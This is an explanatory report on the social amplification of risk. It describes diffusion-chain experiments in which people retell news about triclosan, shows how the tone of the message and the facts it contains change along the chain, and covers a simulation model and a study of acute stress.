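# How warnings change when people pass them on: experiments on the social amplification of risk

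## What the experiments test and how they measure it

People learn about most hazards, such as radon or reactor failures, by reading about them or hearing about them from someone else. A diffusion chain recreates in the laboratory how people pass this information on in conversation. A volunteer reads a few news articles about a chemical, and the experimenter switches off the screen. A second volunteer comes in, and the two talk about the chemical for as long as they like. Then the first volunteer leaves, a third arrives, and the second, who never saw the articles, explains what they heard. This continues for perhaps ten people. The experimenter records every conversation and asks each person how dangerous the chemical seems. Researchers can then use the transcripts to follow a single fact from one person to the next and find where it disappears or changes.

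Each person in the chain is called a link, and the links are numbered from the start. In some later experiments, the links are language models. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) was the first study to pass risk information down such a chain. The information was about the hazard of triclosan, an antibacterial agent.

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the method in 1932 as "serial reproduction", and credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with suggesting that he base an experiment on a parlour game, now known as Chinese whispers or telephone. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter of his book *Remembering* in its modern reprint, Bartlett argued that a rumour or a story gets its final form from many people in succession, so he designed experiments to capture their combined effect. His best-known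 material was a Native American tale that British participants gradually changed to fit their own culture. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain such changes, because a cricket report that he sent down a chain of young men who followed the sport keenly also came out with almost every possible error.

### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) first proposed the theory behind the risk experiments in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes produce enormous public reactions. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radioactivity it released. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought in stricter regulation, hardened opposition to nuclear power and cut the running time of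 reactors around the world. An analyst who multiplied the probability of an accident by the expected deaths would have missed nearly all of these effects.

Their explanation borrows from communications theory, where a source sends signals to a receiver through a series of transmitters. They called the transmitters amplification stations. A station can be the scientist who assesses the risk, a regulator, a newspaper, a campaign group, a local opinion leader or somebody's circle of friends. It receives signals, strengthens some, weakens others, adds or deletes a few, and passes on the result. A message can therefore change twice at every station, once when a person takes it in and again when they retell it.

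An expert counts as a station like any other. Kasperson and colleagues describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency dealt in 1984 with ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. People at the time worried a great deal about chemicals in food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air. The agency had already filtered the message before anyone outside received it, so journalists, politicians and the public heard from the start about tainted food and water but not about the air.

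Consequences then spread beyond the people whom the hazard could physically harm. Kasperson and colleagues compare this to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, and give the example of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a Swiss cheese. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of it because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. Ortwin Renn and others in the group developed the framework's theory further in a 1992 paper.

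The framework covers underreaction to risk as well as overreaction, though its name suggests only overreaction and people often use it that way. In 1988, indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and carcinogenic moulds in peanut butter were all well-documented dangers, but the public took little interest in them. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation. They add that people need some attenuation, because nobody could get through a day while attending to every risk, but that it can also leave them underprotected.

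Two of their conjectures matter for the chains. First, they doubted that reassuring claims can cancel out frightening ones, even when coverage is balanced, and cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Second, they suggested that because friends and co-workers tend to share an outlook, talk among them might raise or lower the perceived risk depending on the group, and different groups' views should diverge. They admitted, though, that researchers knew relatively little about the effects of ordinary conversation.

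### Dread risk

Some hazards seem to frighten people out of proportion to the number they kill. Paul Slovic, a psychologist and one of the framework's authors, had studied this by asking people to rate long lists of hazards. How dangerous is this one? Do people choose to be exposed to it? Can they control it? Would it kill them, and could it kill a great many at once? The answers to the later questions tend to go together: a hazard that people see as uncontrollable they usually also see as fatal, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Slovic called this cluster dread risk. (He found another cluster, which he called unknown risk, for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.)

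Nuclear power is the standard case. In a comparison of 30 activities and technologies that Slovic reported in 1987, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked it as the most dangerous, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. Kasperson and colleagues used the same line of research to explain why a train wreck with many deaths may disturb few people beyond the victims' families, while a small reactor accident can alarm a country. People understand trains, but they take the reactor accident as a sign that nobody is properly in control and that worse may follow.

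### What earlier tests could not see

For decades researchers tested the framework mostly with surveys and studies of news coverage. In one large recent news study, *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) collected 271,854 US articles from 2000 to 2021. Each article contained the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "threat" or "hazard". Software sorted the articles into 32 topics, which the researchers grouped into seven categories. They then looked for days when coverage in a category jumped far above its usual level, after allowing for seasons and long-term trends. A story counted as a "signal event" only if it had at least two such days within a month, with 15 or more articles on each.

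Fourteen events qualified, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and several connected with COVID-19. The pandemic increased risk news as a whole by 72 percent but drew attention away from the opioid crisis and women's health. Researchers could hardly have detected this by studying one event at a time, as they usually had before.

Surveys measure what people think more directly. Xu (2021), in *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19*, analysed 1,537 questionnaires that people in China filled in during one week of February 2020. Xu expected people who followed the epidemic closely to worry more about infection, and tested what affected the strength of that link. It was stronger among people who got news through unofficial channels, such as personal microblogs or friends and relatives, and weaker among those who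 trusted the government more. The researchers recruited respondents through their own social media contacts and those people's contacts, so the sample was not random. About 69 percent of respondents were women.

Even with a better sample, article counts and questionnaires would not record what one person tells another. A count of articles shows how much newspapers printed, and a questionnaire shows what people believed in a given week. If worried people use unofficial channels, the channels may have worried them, or they may have turned to those channels because they were already worried. In a diffusion chain, the researcher knows the original message, has a transcript of each retelling, and can repeat the experiment with new volunteers. This is why Jagiello and Hills (2018), who later ran chains of their own, describe the triclosan experiment as a direct examination of how information changes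 as it spreads. Chains are less realistic, however, because the message follows a single path, there are no newspapers, and the members are strangers who will not meet again.

### Scoring a message

Moussaïd and colleagues scored each conversation in two separate ways, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

*Message content* is the set of separate facts in a message, which the researchers counted as units of information. "Causes cancer in mice" would be one unit and "causes heart disease in mice" another. When someone retells the message, a unit can survive, disappear or change. The researchers marked changed units as distorted.

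*Message signal* is about tone. Coders label every sentence as negative if it points to a danger or criticises the substance, positive if it suggests that the substance is safe or well controlled, and neutral if it does neither. With $n^-$ negative and $n^+$ positive sentences, the signal is

$$\sigma = \frac{n^-}{n^- + n^+}.$$

A message that only reassures has a signal of 0, and one that only alarms has a signal of 1. The fraction excludes neutral sentences.

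Take an invented message about an invented preservative:

1. Sunscreen makers have used the preservative since 1998. *(neutral)*
2. About 40 brands contain it. *(neutral)*
3. In one study it damaged the livers and kidneys of mice. *(negative)*
4. Some swimmers got a rash from it, and one went to hospital. *(negative)*
5. The regulator reviewed it in 2019 and found it safe. *(positive)*
6. The body clears it within a day, mostly in urine. *(positive)*

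On a plausible count, this has 11 units of information, with one in the second sentence and two in each of the others. Two sentences are negative and two are positive, so the signal is 2/4, or 0.5. Now suppose three people retell it.

| Version | Units | Negative / positive / neutral | Signal | Negative share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Ana: "It's in sunscreen. It damaged the livers of mice. The regulator found it safe." | 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
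| Ben: repeats sentences 3 to 6 | 8 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Carla: repeats sentences 3 to 5 | 6 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 0.67 | 67% |

Ana drops eight of the eleven facts, but the signal stays the same. Ben leaves out only the date and the number of brands, so his listener still hears one reassuring sentence for every worrying one. Because his message is shorter, the share of worrying sentences rises from a third to a half. A researcher who measured that share would report that Ben had amplified the risk, while one who used the signal would report no change. Only Carla raises the signal, though she says nothing false and keeps twice as many facts as Ana.

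Because the signal is a ratio, it can rise while the number of alarming sentences falls, as long as the reassuring ones disappear faster. It counts a rash the same as liver damage. It can also change sharply when messages are short, as they are towards the end of a chain. If the next person drops Carla's one positive sentence, the signal rises from 0.67 to 1. If a person mentions neither dangers nor safety, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the signal has no value, so it doesn't capture a complete failure to pass on the warning.

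The experiments also measure *risk perception*, which is how dangerous a person says the hazard is. In the triclosan experiment, participants marked a point on a line running from "Not dangerous at all" to "Extremely dangerous". The message and the listener's opinion need not change together, since a person may hear a frightening account and stay calm. In this report, *amplification* means a rise along the chain in either the message signal or risk perception, so each use of the term must specify which. *Attenuation* means a fall in either, and includes warnings that stop partway along the chain.

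### More alarming, less accurate

Kasperson and colleagues, who proposed the framework, rejected the division into a true risk and a socially distorted one, and did not use "amplified" to mean "exaggerated". They thought that a strong public reaction could correct a technical assessment that had left out real costs, as at Three Mile Island.

Critics have replied that the word "amplification" then has no clear meaning. The sociologist Arie Rip raised the problem in 1988, and the James Hutton Institute's 2019 blog essay *It was like the Titanic* raises it again: showing that a risk gets too much attention requires some idea of the right amount, which the framework doesn't provide. For example, it gives no way to decide how many mentions of Zika on Twitter are too many. Bryce and colleagues, who work within the framework, also note that researchers have complained of a lack of clear criteria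 for deciding whether amplification has occurred.

Diffusion chains answer part of this objection. Because the starting material is fixed, a researcher can measure how much more negative the tenth link's message is than the first's. This doesn't show whether the message is too negative, because the starting material may itself be wrong. For triclosan, it consisted of articles from the first page of a Google search, which give a fair picture of what a curious person would read but are not an estimate of the danger.

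Carla's signal is 0.67 whether or not the invented preservative is dangerous. If a large trial later shows that it is a serious cause of liver disease, her lopsided version gave her listener a better idea of the danger than the balanced original did. If the trial finds nothing, she misled them. Errors of fact can also leave the tone unchanged. For example, someone who moves the regulator's review from 2019 to 2009 makes the message less accurate but no more frightening. To call a retelling an exaggeration, a researcher needs evidence from outside the chain about the size of the hazard, and that evidence sometimes arrives late. The Hutton essay gives the example of Grenfell Tower, the London block of flats that burned in 2017. People agreed after the fire that the danger there had received too little attention.

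## The triclosan chains

In 2013, some soaps, toothpastes and cosmetics contained triclosan. Moussaïd and colleagues ran an experiment that year with 152 volunteers. Only one had heard of triclosan, and that person could not answer basic questions about it. Almost everything the volunteers said about it therefore came from the experiment or from their existing feelings about chemicals in general.

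Nobody can say how alarmed the last person in a chain should have been, because the danger of triclosan is disputed. Official bodies have reached different conclusions about how much exposure is acceptable. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration banned it from consumer hand soaps and body washes. *Triclosan Linked to Higher Breast Cancer Risk* explains that manufacturers had not shown it was both safe for long-term daily use and more effective than plain soap. The ban did not cover toothpaste, mouthwash, hand sanitiser or the soap that hospitals use. The Government of Canada found that the doses that affected the livers of mice were 416 to 5,400 times the general population's estimated intake, and considered that margin adequate. Brown University's *Antimicrobial common in everyday items linked to allergic conditions in children* (2025) pointed to a possible new harm, and noted that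 some cutting boards, personal care items and clothing still contain the chemical.

### Six articles and a conversation

The researchers invited twelve people to each of 15 sessions. Some didn't turn up, so the chains had between seven and twelve people, and the analysis covers only the first ten in each. Five chains had fewer than ten people, so figures for the end of the chain come from fewer conversations than those for the start.

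The volunteers filled in a first questionnaire in a waiting room, under instructions not to interact. The first of them then went into the experimental room and read six articles on a screen, with three minutes for each. The order of the articles varied from chain to chain. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) used the same six texts in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* and listed their sources: Wikipedia, the German news magazine Focus Online, Greenpeace, the German Environment Agency, a cosmetics trade association and the Canadian campaign group Environmental Defense.

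Participants were then told only to discuss triclosan freely. This is closer to everyday talk than a memory test, but it makes a missing fact harder to interpret. The transcripts show where a fact disappeared, but not whether the speaker forgot it, found it dull or disbelieved it, or whether the listener steered the talk elsewhere. A second set of chains, in which people had to repeat everything they could remember, would have helped to separate forgetting a fact from choosing to leave it out.

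After passing the message on, each volunteer filled in a second questionnaire in another room. Everyone received 15 euros. The team then transcribed the recordings, translated them from German into English and coded them for content and signal.

To measure message content, the researchers listed 61 units of information from all the conversations. They sorted these into four groups: side effects, places where triclosan is found, personal anecdotes, and everything else. The groups had subgroups. "Side effects", for instance, contained "in mice", which contained seven classes, including cancer and heart disease. To measure the message signal, two coders worked separately from the same instruction sheet, and the team averaged their results. The coders scored only what the informed speaker said, so a listener's remarks did not affect the score until it was their turn to explain.

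### Most of the facts disappear

The researchers map one chain in detail. Its first speaker mentioned 30 units of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven units that were not in the first message. Two of these lasted to the end, so the final account contained five units.

Since only the first person had read the articles, these additions came from the volunteers' memories, guesses or misunderstandings. Some may have been true. Anecdotes also counted as units, so a volunteer who mentioned seeing triclosan listed on a toothpaste tube would have added one, and might well have been right.

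Across all 15 chains, the chance that a unit would disappear between one person and the next was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 0.2. At that rate, a message loses about half its facts in three retellings. The mapped chain fits this reasonably well. It lost 17 of its 30 units at the first step, and if the remaining 13 had each faced a 0.2 chance of loss at eight further steps, about two would have survived:

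$$13 \times 0.8^{8} \approx 2.2.$$

The early losses are probably heavy because someone who has just spent 18 minutes reading has far more material than they are likely to bring up in a chat, and the listener hears it only once. By the fourth or fifth person, the message is short enough that people can remember most of it.

Writing the message down doesn't seem to prevent these losses. In *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018), people wrote to the next person instead of talking, and on average 35 to 37 percent of statements were lost at each step. These averages include the early steps, which the figure of 0.2 leaves out, so the comparison doesn't show that writing is worse.

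The chance that a speaker would distort a unit, or add a new one, stayed about the same throughout the chain. None of these probabilities differed significantly among the four groups of facts. A side effect was about as likely to drop out as an anecdote or the name of a product. This is surprising if one expects people to remember frightening facts better than dull ones.

### The chains end up on different subjects

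The researchers noticed that the chains came to focus on different issues. One focused on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage. Two people at the ends of different chains might have found little in common to discuss, though both accounts came from the same six articles.

To measure this, the researchers compared the chains in pairs. They took all the facts in one chain's message at a given position and calculated what fraction of them was missing from the other chain's message at the same position. In words,

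$$\text{differentiation} = \frac{\text{facts in the first message that the second lacks}}{\text{all facts in the first message}}.$$

A value of 0 means the second message contains everything in the first, and a value of 1 means they share nothing. Suppose the fifth person in one chain mentions toothpaste, tumours in mice and breast milk, while the fifth person in another mentions toothpaste and Greenpeace. Two of the first person's three facts are missing from the second message, so the differentiation is 0.67. In the other direction, one fact out of two is missing, so it is 0.5. The researchers calculated differentiation for every pair in both directions.

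The average divergence was 0.53 at the first position and 0.87 at the tenth. The curve fitted to the averages reaches about 0.71 by the third position, so more than half of the increase happened within two steps. Although all the first speakers had just read the same six articles, on average more than half of what one of them said was missing from what another said.

Part of the rise in differentiation comes from the messages getting shorter, which would make them less alike even if speakers picked facts at random from the list of 61. If two speakers each picked 30 facts this way, each would leave out 31, and the expected differentiation would be 31/61, or about 0.51. If they each picked only five, it would be 56/61, or about 0.92. The first and last messages in the mapped chain contained 30 and five facts, though the numbers in other chains will have differed.

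The triclosan chains did not converge on the same short story, and differentiation did not fall. This counts against the possibility that certain vivid facts stuck in everybody's mind while the rest dropped out. A public health agency that released these six articles would have had trouble predicting which few points people would still be discussing ten conversations later.

### Reassurance fades faster than warning

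Sentences of every kind became rarer along the chains, but positive ones did so fastest. The researchers expressed the number of sentences at each position as a fraction of the number at the first, and fitted curves to the results. At position $x$, the fractions are

$$\text{positive: } x^{-0.96} \qquad \text{negative: } x^{-0.62}.$$

By the tenth position about 11 percent of the positive sentences and 24 percent of the negative ones remain. Here is what the curves imply for an imaginary message that starts with ten of each. (The real articles leaned towards warnings.)

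| Position | Positive sentences | Negative sentences | Message signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.69 |

The signal rises from 0.50 to 0.69, which is amplification of the message signal. Over the same ten positions, the amount of alarming talk falls by about three quarters. The tenth speaker offers two or three warnings where the first offered ten, but has only about one reassurance left to set against them. (These are totals, and include sentences that people added along the way, so the two or three warnings at the end need not be any of the original ten.)

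The shift toward negative sentences is also gradual. Dividing one curve by the other shows that the ratio of negative to positive sentences grows as $x^{0.34}$. Starting from one to one, it reaches two to one at about the eighth person. If the same curves continued, it would reach four to one at about the 59th person. By then the average message would contain less than one negative sentence, so the topic would more or less have died out before the conversation became overwhelmingly alarming.

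The curve for all sentences together has an exponent of 0.57, which leaves about 27 percent of them at the tenth position. Positive and negative sentences both declined faster than this, so neutral ones must have declined more slowly. On these curves, the share of sentences that were negative is about a tenth smaller at the end of the chain than at the start. The exponents for negative sentences (0.62) and all sentences (0.57) are so close that the true share may have stayed level, but there is no sign that it rose. The signal rose because the volunteers stopped mentioning reasons for reassurance and because its calculation leaves out neutral sentences.

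The message at the end of the chain will seem more worrying than the one at the start to someone who weighs warnings against reassurances, but less worrying to someone who reacts to the number and detail of the dangers. The questionnaires give some support to the idea that people weigh warnings against reassurances, since the volunteers' opinions tended to move towards the signal of the message they had received.

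The clear upward trend in the paper is in the message signal. Public descriptions of the experiment tend to confuse this with people becoming steadily more worried from one end of the chain to the other. In the video *How Does Risk Perception Change over the Course of Communication Chains?*, Gaissmaier, one of the researchers, describes "an amplification of risk perception". Innovations report's *Risk Perception*, a reprint of the press release, refers to an increasingly alarmist perception of potential risks. The volunteers' final opinions varied widely because they had started with such different views.

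The persistence of negative sentences seems at odds with the finding that side effects disappeared as fast as other facts. One reason may be that the four groups of facts don't correspond to tone. "Everything else" could include both a protest against triclosan and a regulator's approval of it. Speakers can also add negative sentences without adding facts, by saying that they would never buy such a soap or by spending three sentences on a single side effect. The growing imbalance in tone may therefore be due partly to how people talked about the facts they kept, and less to which facts they kept. Side effects may also have lasted slightly longer than other facts, but 15 chains were too few to detect it.

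### Individual speakers pull in both directions

The curves average over everybody. To see what each person did to the message, Moussaïd and colleagues calculated two filtering coefficients for every speaker. One is the number of negative sentences at that speaker's position divided by the number at the position before, and the other does the same for positive sentences:

$$k^- = \frac{n^-_{p}}{n^-_{p-1}} \qquad k^+ = \frac{n^+_{p}}{n^+_{p-1}}.$$

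The coefficient is below 1 if the speaker passed on fewer sentences of that kind than they had heard, and above 1 if they passed on more.

Suppose a woman hears eight warnings and four reassurances, and passes on six warnings and two reassurances. Her $k^-$ is 6/8, or 0.75, and her $k^+$ is 2/4, or 0.5. She might think she toned the story down, since she left out two of the dangers, but she raised the signal from 0.67 to 0.75. A speaker tilts the message when the two coefficients differ, and the message can become more alarming even if neither coefficient exceeds 1.

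On average $k^-$ was higher than $k^+$, and a difference of that size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Most speakers kept more of the negative than of the positive, but some did the reverse and others treated the two about equally. A worried speaker might therefore pass the message to someone who softened it. This softening was limited, because a person who had never heard about a favourable safety review could say that the chemical was probably fine but could not pass on the review.

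The coefficients are noisy, especially late in a chain. Someone who hears one reassurance and offers two has a $k^+$ of 2, the same as someone who turns ten into twenty. $k^+$ is undefined for someone who hears no reassurances, because the denominator is zero. By the tenth position of the imaginary message above, the average speaker has only about one positive sentence, so a single remark can make a person look like a strong amplifier or attenuator.

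The researchers then asked whether people slanted the message towards their own opinion. They compared each speaker's difference, $k^- - k^+$, with how dangerous that speaker considered triclosan. People who thought it more dangerous tended to favour warnings, but the correlation was only 0.25, which means that opinions accounted for about 6 percent of the variation between speakers. In the innovations report article, co-author Henry Brighton describes people as singling out "the information that fits their preconceptions". Some of them evidently did, but a volunteer's opinion would have been of little help in predicting how they would retell the story.

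Even this weak correlation is hard to interpret, because volunteers gave their opinions in the second questionnaire, after they had passed the message on. Spending several minutes describing the dangers of triclosan to a stranger may have made a volunteer more worried. An alarming message from the previous speaker could also have influenced both the volunteer's opinion and what they chose to repeat.

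Popovic and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking people how concerned they were before they read anything. Each person then read the six articles and wrote a single message, so each chain was only one person long. People who were more concerned at the outset wrote more negative messages, with a correlation of 0.29. This is better evidence that existing opinions shape the message, because the opinions were measured first. The effect was again small, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in how negative the messages were.

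### One hazard, one set of articles

All 15 chains were about triclosan, and all the volunteers took part in German in the same country. Triclosan is an invisible additive with an unfamiliar name and no obvious appeal, so it may attract suspicion more easily than a hazard that people enjoy, such as sunbathing or alcohol. The experiment didn't test whether reassurances about such hazards would disappear as quickly.

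A more serious problem is that every chain started with the same six articles. Warnings may have lasted longer because of negativity bias, the tendency to notice, remember or pass on bad news more than comparable neutral or good news. They may also have lasted longer because the articles contained more of them. If three articles mentioned tumours and only one mentioned a favourable review, the first speaker would probably remember the tumours better even without a preference for bad news. The next person would hear about the tumours several times and about the review once, if at all.

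Both explanations fit the data. Starting half the chains with mostly reassuring articles could have distinguished between them. If warnings had still outlasted reassurances in those chains, negativity bias would be the better explanation. If reassurances had lasted longer, that would suggest that conversation tends to preserve whichever tone is more common at the start, and that the triclosan result partly reflects what Google returned in early 2013.

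The volunteers' prior views of triclosan are also somewhat uncertain. Because almost nobody had heard of it, the first questionnaire measured their views indirectly, through a question about the use of chemicals in food and cosmetics. Their average answer was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treated the answers as the volunteers' prior views of triclosan and used the average as the average starting opinion in a computer model of the chains.

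Popovic and colleagues told volunteers that triclosan was a chemical in everyday products and asked how concerned they were about it. Most of these people had never heard of it either, and their average answer was just under 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who worried about chemicals in general tended to worry about triclosan too, but the correlation was 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The gap between 0.65 and 0.30 may overstate the problem, because the two experiments had different volunteers and one asked about danger while the other asked about concern. Still, it suggests that the people in the 2013 chains may have started out less worried about triclosan than their answers about chemicals implied. If so, someone wary of chemicals in general but with no particular view of triclosan would appear to have changed their mind during the experiment, when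 they had only answered a different question.

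## How one person's view tilts the message

Each volunteer in a triclosan chain listened to the previous person and then spoke to the next. What they heard could change their opinion, and their opinion could change what they passed on. A slight tilt can therefore grow if every person adds a little to it. The 15 chains varied too much for Moussaïd and colleagues to study this feedback in isolation, so they built a computer model of it. Five years later, Popovic and colleagues used the same articles and equation to find out how acute stress affects a single link in a chain.

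### How far a message moves its listener

The model puts opinions on a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). A listener's view changes according to

$$\text{new view} = \text{prior view} + s \times (\text{signal} - \text{prior view}).$$

The influence factor $s$ is how far a message moves a person's view toward the message signal, as a fraction of the initial gap between them. If $s$ is 0, the listener ignores the message, and if it is 1, the listener adopts it completely. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated $s$ at 0.45 from the volunteers' questionnaires, consistent with earlier estimates of 0.3 to 0.5.

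Suppose a message has a signal of 0.80 and each listener moves 45 percent of the way toward it. A listener who starts at 0.30 becomes more worried and ends at about 0.53, while one who starts at 0.90 becomes slightly less worried and ends at about 0.86.

The equation assumes that tone and danger are on the same scale, so a message in which half the evaluative sentences are negative should pull everyone towards a danger rating of 0.5. This is convenient, but there is no particular reason why it should be true. One credible sentence about cancer might outweigh three about regulatory approval. The equation also gives a two-sentence message the same pull as a forty-sentence one if the signal is the same.

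### A neutral message in three groups

In the simulation, a message consists only of a number of warnings and a number of reassurances. Each person hears it, updates their view according to the equation, and makes two changes before passing it on. They add a warning with a probability equal to their new view, and otherwise drop one. They drop a reassurance with the same probability, and otherwise add one. Someone whose new view is 0.8 has an 80% chance of adding a warning.

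(The preprint of the paper words this rule the other way round, so that a speaker convinced of the danger would always add a reassurance and drop a warning. This must be a slip. Under that rule a worried group would steadily turn any message into a comforting one, and the preprint's own text and graphs show the opposite.)

Moussaïd and colleagues started some simulated chains with ten warnings and ten reassurances (a signal of 0.5) and varied the people who passed the message on.

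In a worried group, everyone starts with a view of 1. The first listener's view falls to

$$1 + 0.45 \times (0.5 - 1) = 0.775.$$

The neutral message has calmed this person a little, but they are still worried enough to be more likely to add a warning than to drop one. On average, the second listener hears slightly more than ten warnings and slightly fewer than ten reassurances, so the message calms them slightly less. The table shows the average change from speaker to speaker, leaving out random variation. Its last two columns show a group whose prior views average 0.65, as the volunteers' did.

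| Speaker | Worried group: view after listening | Signal passed on | Group averaging 0.65: view after listening | Signal passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

By the tenth speaker, the worried group's message contains about 17 warnings and three reassurances. Eventually no reassurances are left and people hear only what they already believed, so the original message no longer affects anyone.

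The mixed group has the same spread of opinions as the volunteers, with a standard deviation of 0.22. About a quarter of its members start below 0.5, and they tend to soften the message. The signal still rises, but slowly. Opinions at the end of the chain remain scattered because, with an influence factor of 0.45, more than half of each person's final view comes from their initial view.

Even a neutral group, where everyone starts at 0.5, can drift towards alarm or reassurance by chance. The first listener's view stays at exactly 0.5, so they are equally likely to add or drop a warning, and equally likely to add or drop a reassurance. If the two changes are independent, the message has a one in four chance of coming out with 11 warnings and nine reassurances. The next listener then moves to 0.5225 and becomes very slightly more likely to add a warning than to drop one. The next change can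 easily undo such a small tilt. But if chance takes the message to 14 warnings and six reassurances, the next listener moves to 0.59. Warnings are now more likely to increase than to decrease, which makes the following listener more worried again. Chance can lead to reassurance in the same way.

In the long run, most of these chains end up near one extreme or the other. Their average signal is still 0.5, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the change.

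The equation also shows where the tipping point lies. A message becomes more alarming, on average, whenever its listeners end up above 0.5 after hearing it. With an influence factor of 0.45, this happens when

$$0.55 \times \text{prior view} + 0.45 \times \text{signal} > 0.5.$$

People who start at 0.65 tend to make a message more alarming if its signal is above about 0.32. They would do so even if the message began with three reassurances for every two warnings, though the change would be very slow. A message may therefore strengthen a group's existing bias even when it originally supported the opposite view, as Moussaïd and colleagues say. If the signal eventually reaches 1, a person who starts at 0.65 ends up at 0.81. In the simulations, most messages had become strongly alarming or strongly reassuring after 50 retellings.

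In an earlier model, described in *Opinion Formation and the Collective Dynamics of Risk Perception* (Moussaïd, 2013), people could look up news themselves as well as swap it with neighbours. The model placed 2,500 simulated people on a grid and gave them access to 101 news items, ranging evenly from completely reassuring to completely alarming. People gave full weight to items close to their own view, less weight to those further away and none to those that strongly contradicted it, and they told their neighbours the item they gave the most weight. When they talked a lot and looked up little, the grid split into worried and unworried neighbourhoods, even though the news was balanced. When they did a lot of both, most of them converged on a view near 0.5, the middle of the range. People in a diffusion chain can't look anything up, so their situation resembles the conditions that produced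 the most division in this model.

### What the simulation leaves out

In a plain-language summary of their stress experiment, Popovic and colleagues say that talk amplifies risk because alarming information spreads further than reassuring information and because people prefer to share whatever fits their beliefs. The 2015 simulation includes only the second effect. Its speakers have no general preference for bad news, so a group that started at 0.35 would tone down a neutral message as much as a group that started at 0.65 would play it up. Under this model, the signal in the triclosan chains rose because the volunteers were already wary of chemicals, but negativity bias could have produced the same rise in people with no prior view.

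Simulated messages also stay at about 20 statements on average, because an expected gain in warnings is always matched by an expected loss of reassurances. Real messages get shorter, so each statement makes up a larger share of the message, and chance probably matters more in real conversations than in the simulation.

Only their view and chance determine how the simulated speakers change the message, whereas the real volunteers' opinions explained very little of how they tilted it. Jagiello and Hills likewise found that the negativity of what people wrote depended much more on the message they had received than on their prior view.

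Moussaïd and colleagues checked the simulation against the experiment. At the tenth position, the simulated signals and opinions did not differ significantly from the real ones (p = 0.57 for signals and 0.08 for opinions). But only ten chains were that long, so the test would have detected only a large mismatch, and the difference in opinions was still close to significant.

### The same articles after a stress test

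If the loop depends on people's opinions, anything that affects how they take in a warning could speed it up or slow it down. Popovic and colleagues tested this with acute stress. They analysed 141 people, each the only link in a chain, so nobody had to retell a message they had received.

Before reading the triclosan articles, 73 participants went through a standard stress procedure. They had five minutes to prepare a case for getting a job of their choice. They then spoke for three minutes in front of a camera and two interviewers in white coats, who showed no emotion and told them to keep talking if they stopped early. Next they counted down from a four-digit number in steps of 17, starting again whenever they made a mistake. The 68 people in the control group wrote down their arguments for their own use and silently counted down in ones.

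Everyone then rated their concern about triclosan from 0 to 100, read the articles, spent 17 minutes on their message and rated their concern again. Average concern started at 26.4 in the control group and rose by 23.4 points, while in the stress group it started at 32.6 and rose by 11.3.

To calculate the influence factor, the researchers divided each rise by the gap between the group's starting view and the signal of the articles, which was 0.81:

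$$s_{\text{control}} = \frac{0.234}{0.81 - 0.264} \approx 0.43 \qquad s_{\text{stress}} = \frac{0.113}{0.81 - 0.326} \approx 0.23.$$

The stressed participants started closer to the articles' signal, so the equation predicts a slightly smaller rise for them anyway. But this explains little of the difference, because closing 43 percent of their gap would still have raised their concern by about 21 points.

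The effect of stress looks smaller in the ratings participants gave after reading. The controls averaged 49.8 and the stressed participants 44.0, a difference of about six points. The other six points of the difference between the two groups' rises come from the stressed group's higher starting ratings. The stress test may have raised those starting ratings, or the gap may have been luck, since one that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. If it was luck, the two influence factors exaggerate the effect of stress.

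The researchers also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in people's saliva and asked them how stressed they felt. The more a person's cortisol rose, the less their concern rose (correlation −0.30). Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about five points of the difference between the groups to cortisol. But people who felt more stressed reported more concern about triclosan before reading (correlation 0.19) and after (0.28). Those who felt stressed when they arrived also wrote more negative messages.

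Timing helps explain how both can be true. People stopped feeling stressed soon after the interview and the arithmetic, but their cortisol remained high while they read. Popovic and colleagues suggest that cortisol helps the body calm down after a threat, partly by directing attention away from bad news. The evidence is stronger for the effect of the stress test. The researchers decided at random who took it, so the test probably caused the smaller rise in concern. They did not control how stressed people felt when they arrived, and an anxious person may feel more stressed and also worry more about chemicals without one causing the other.

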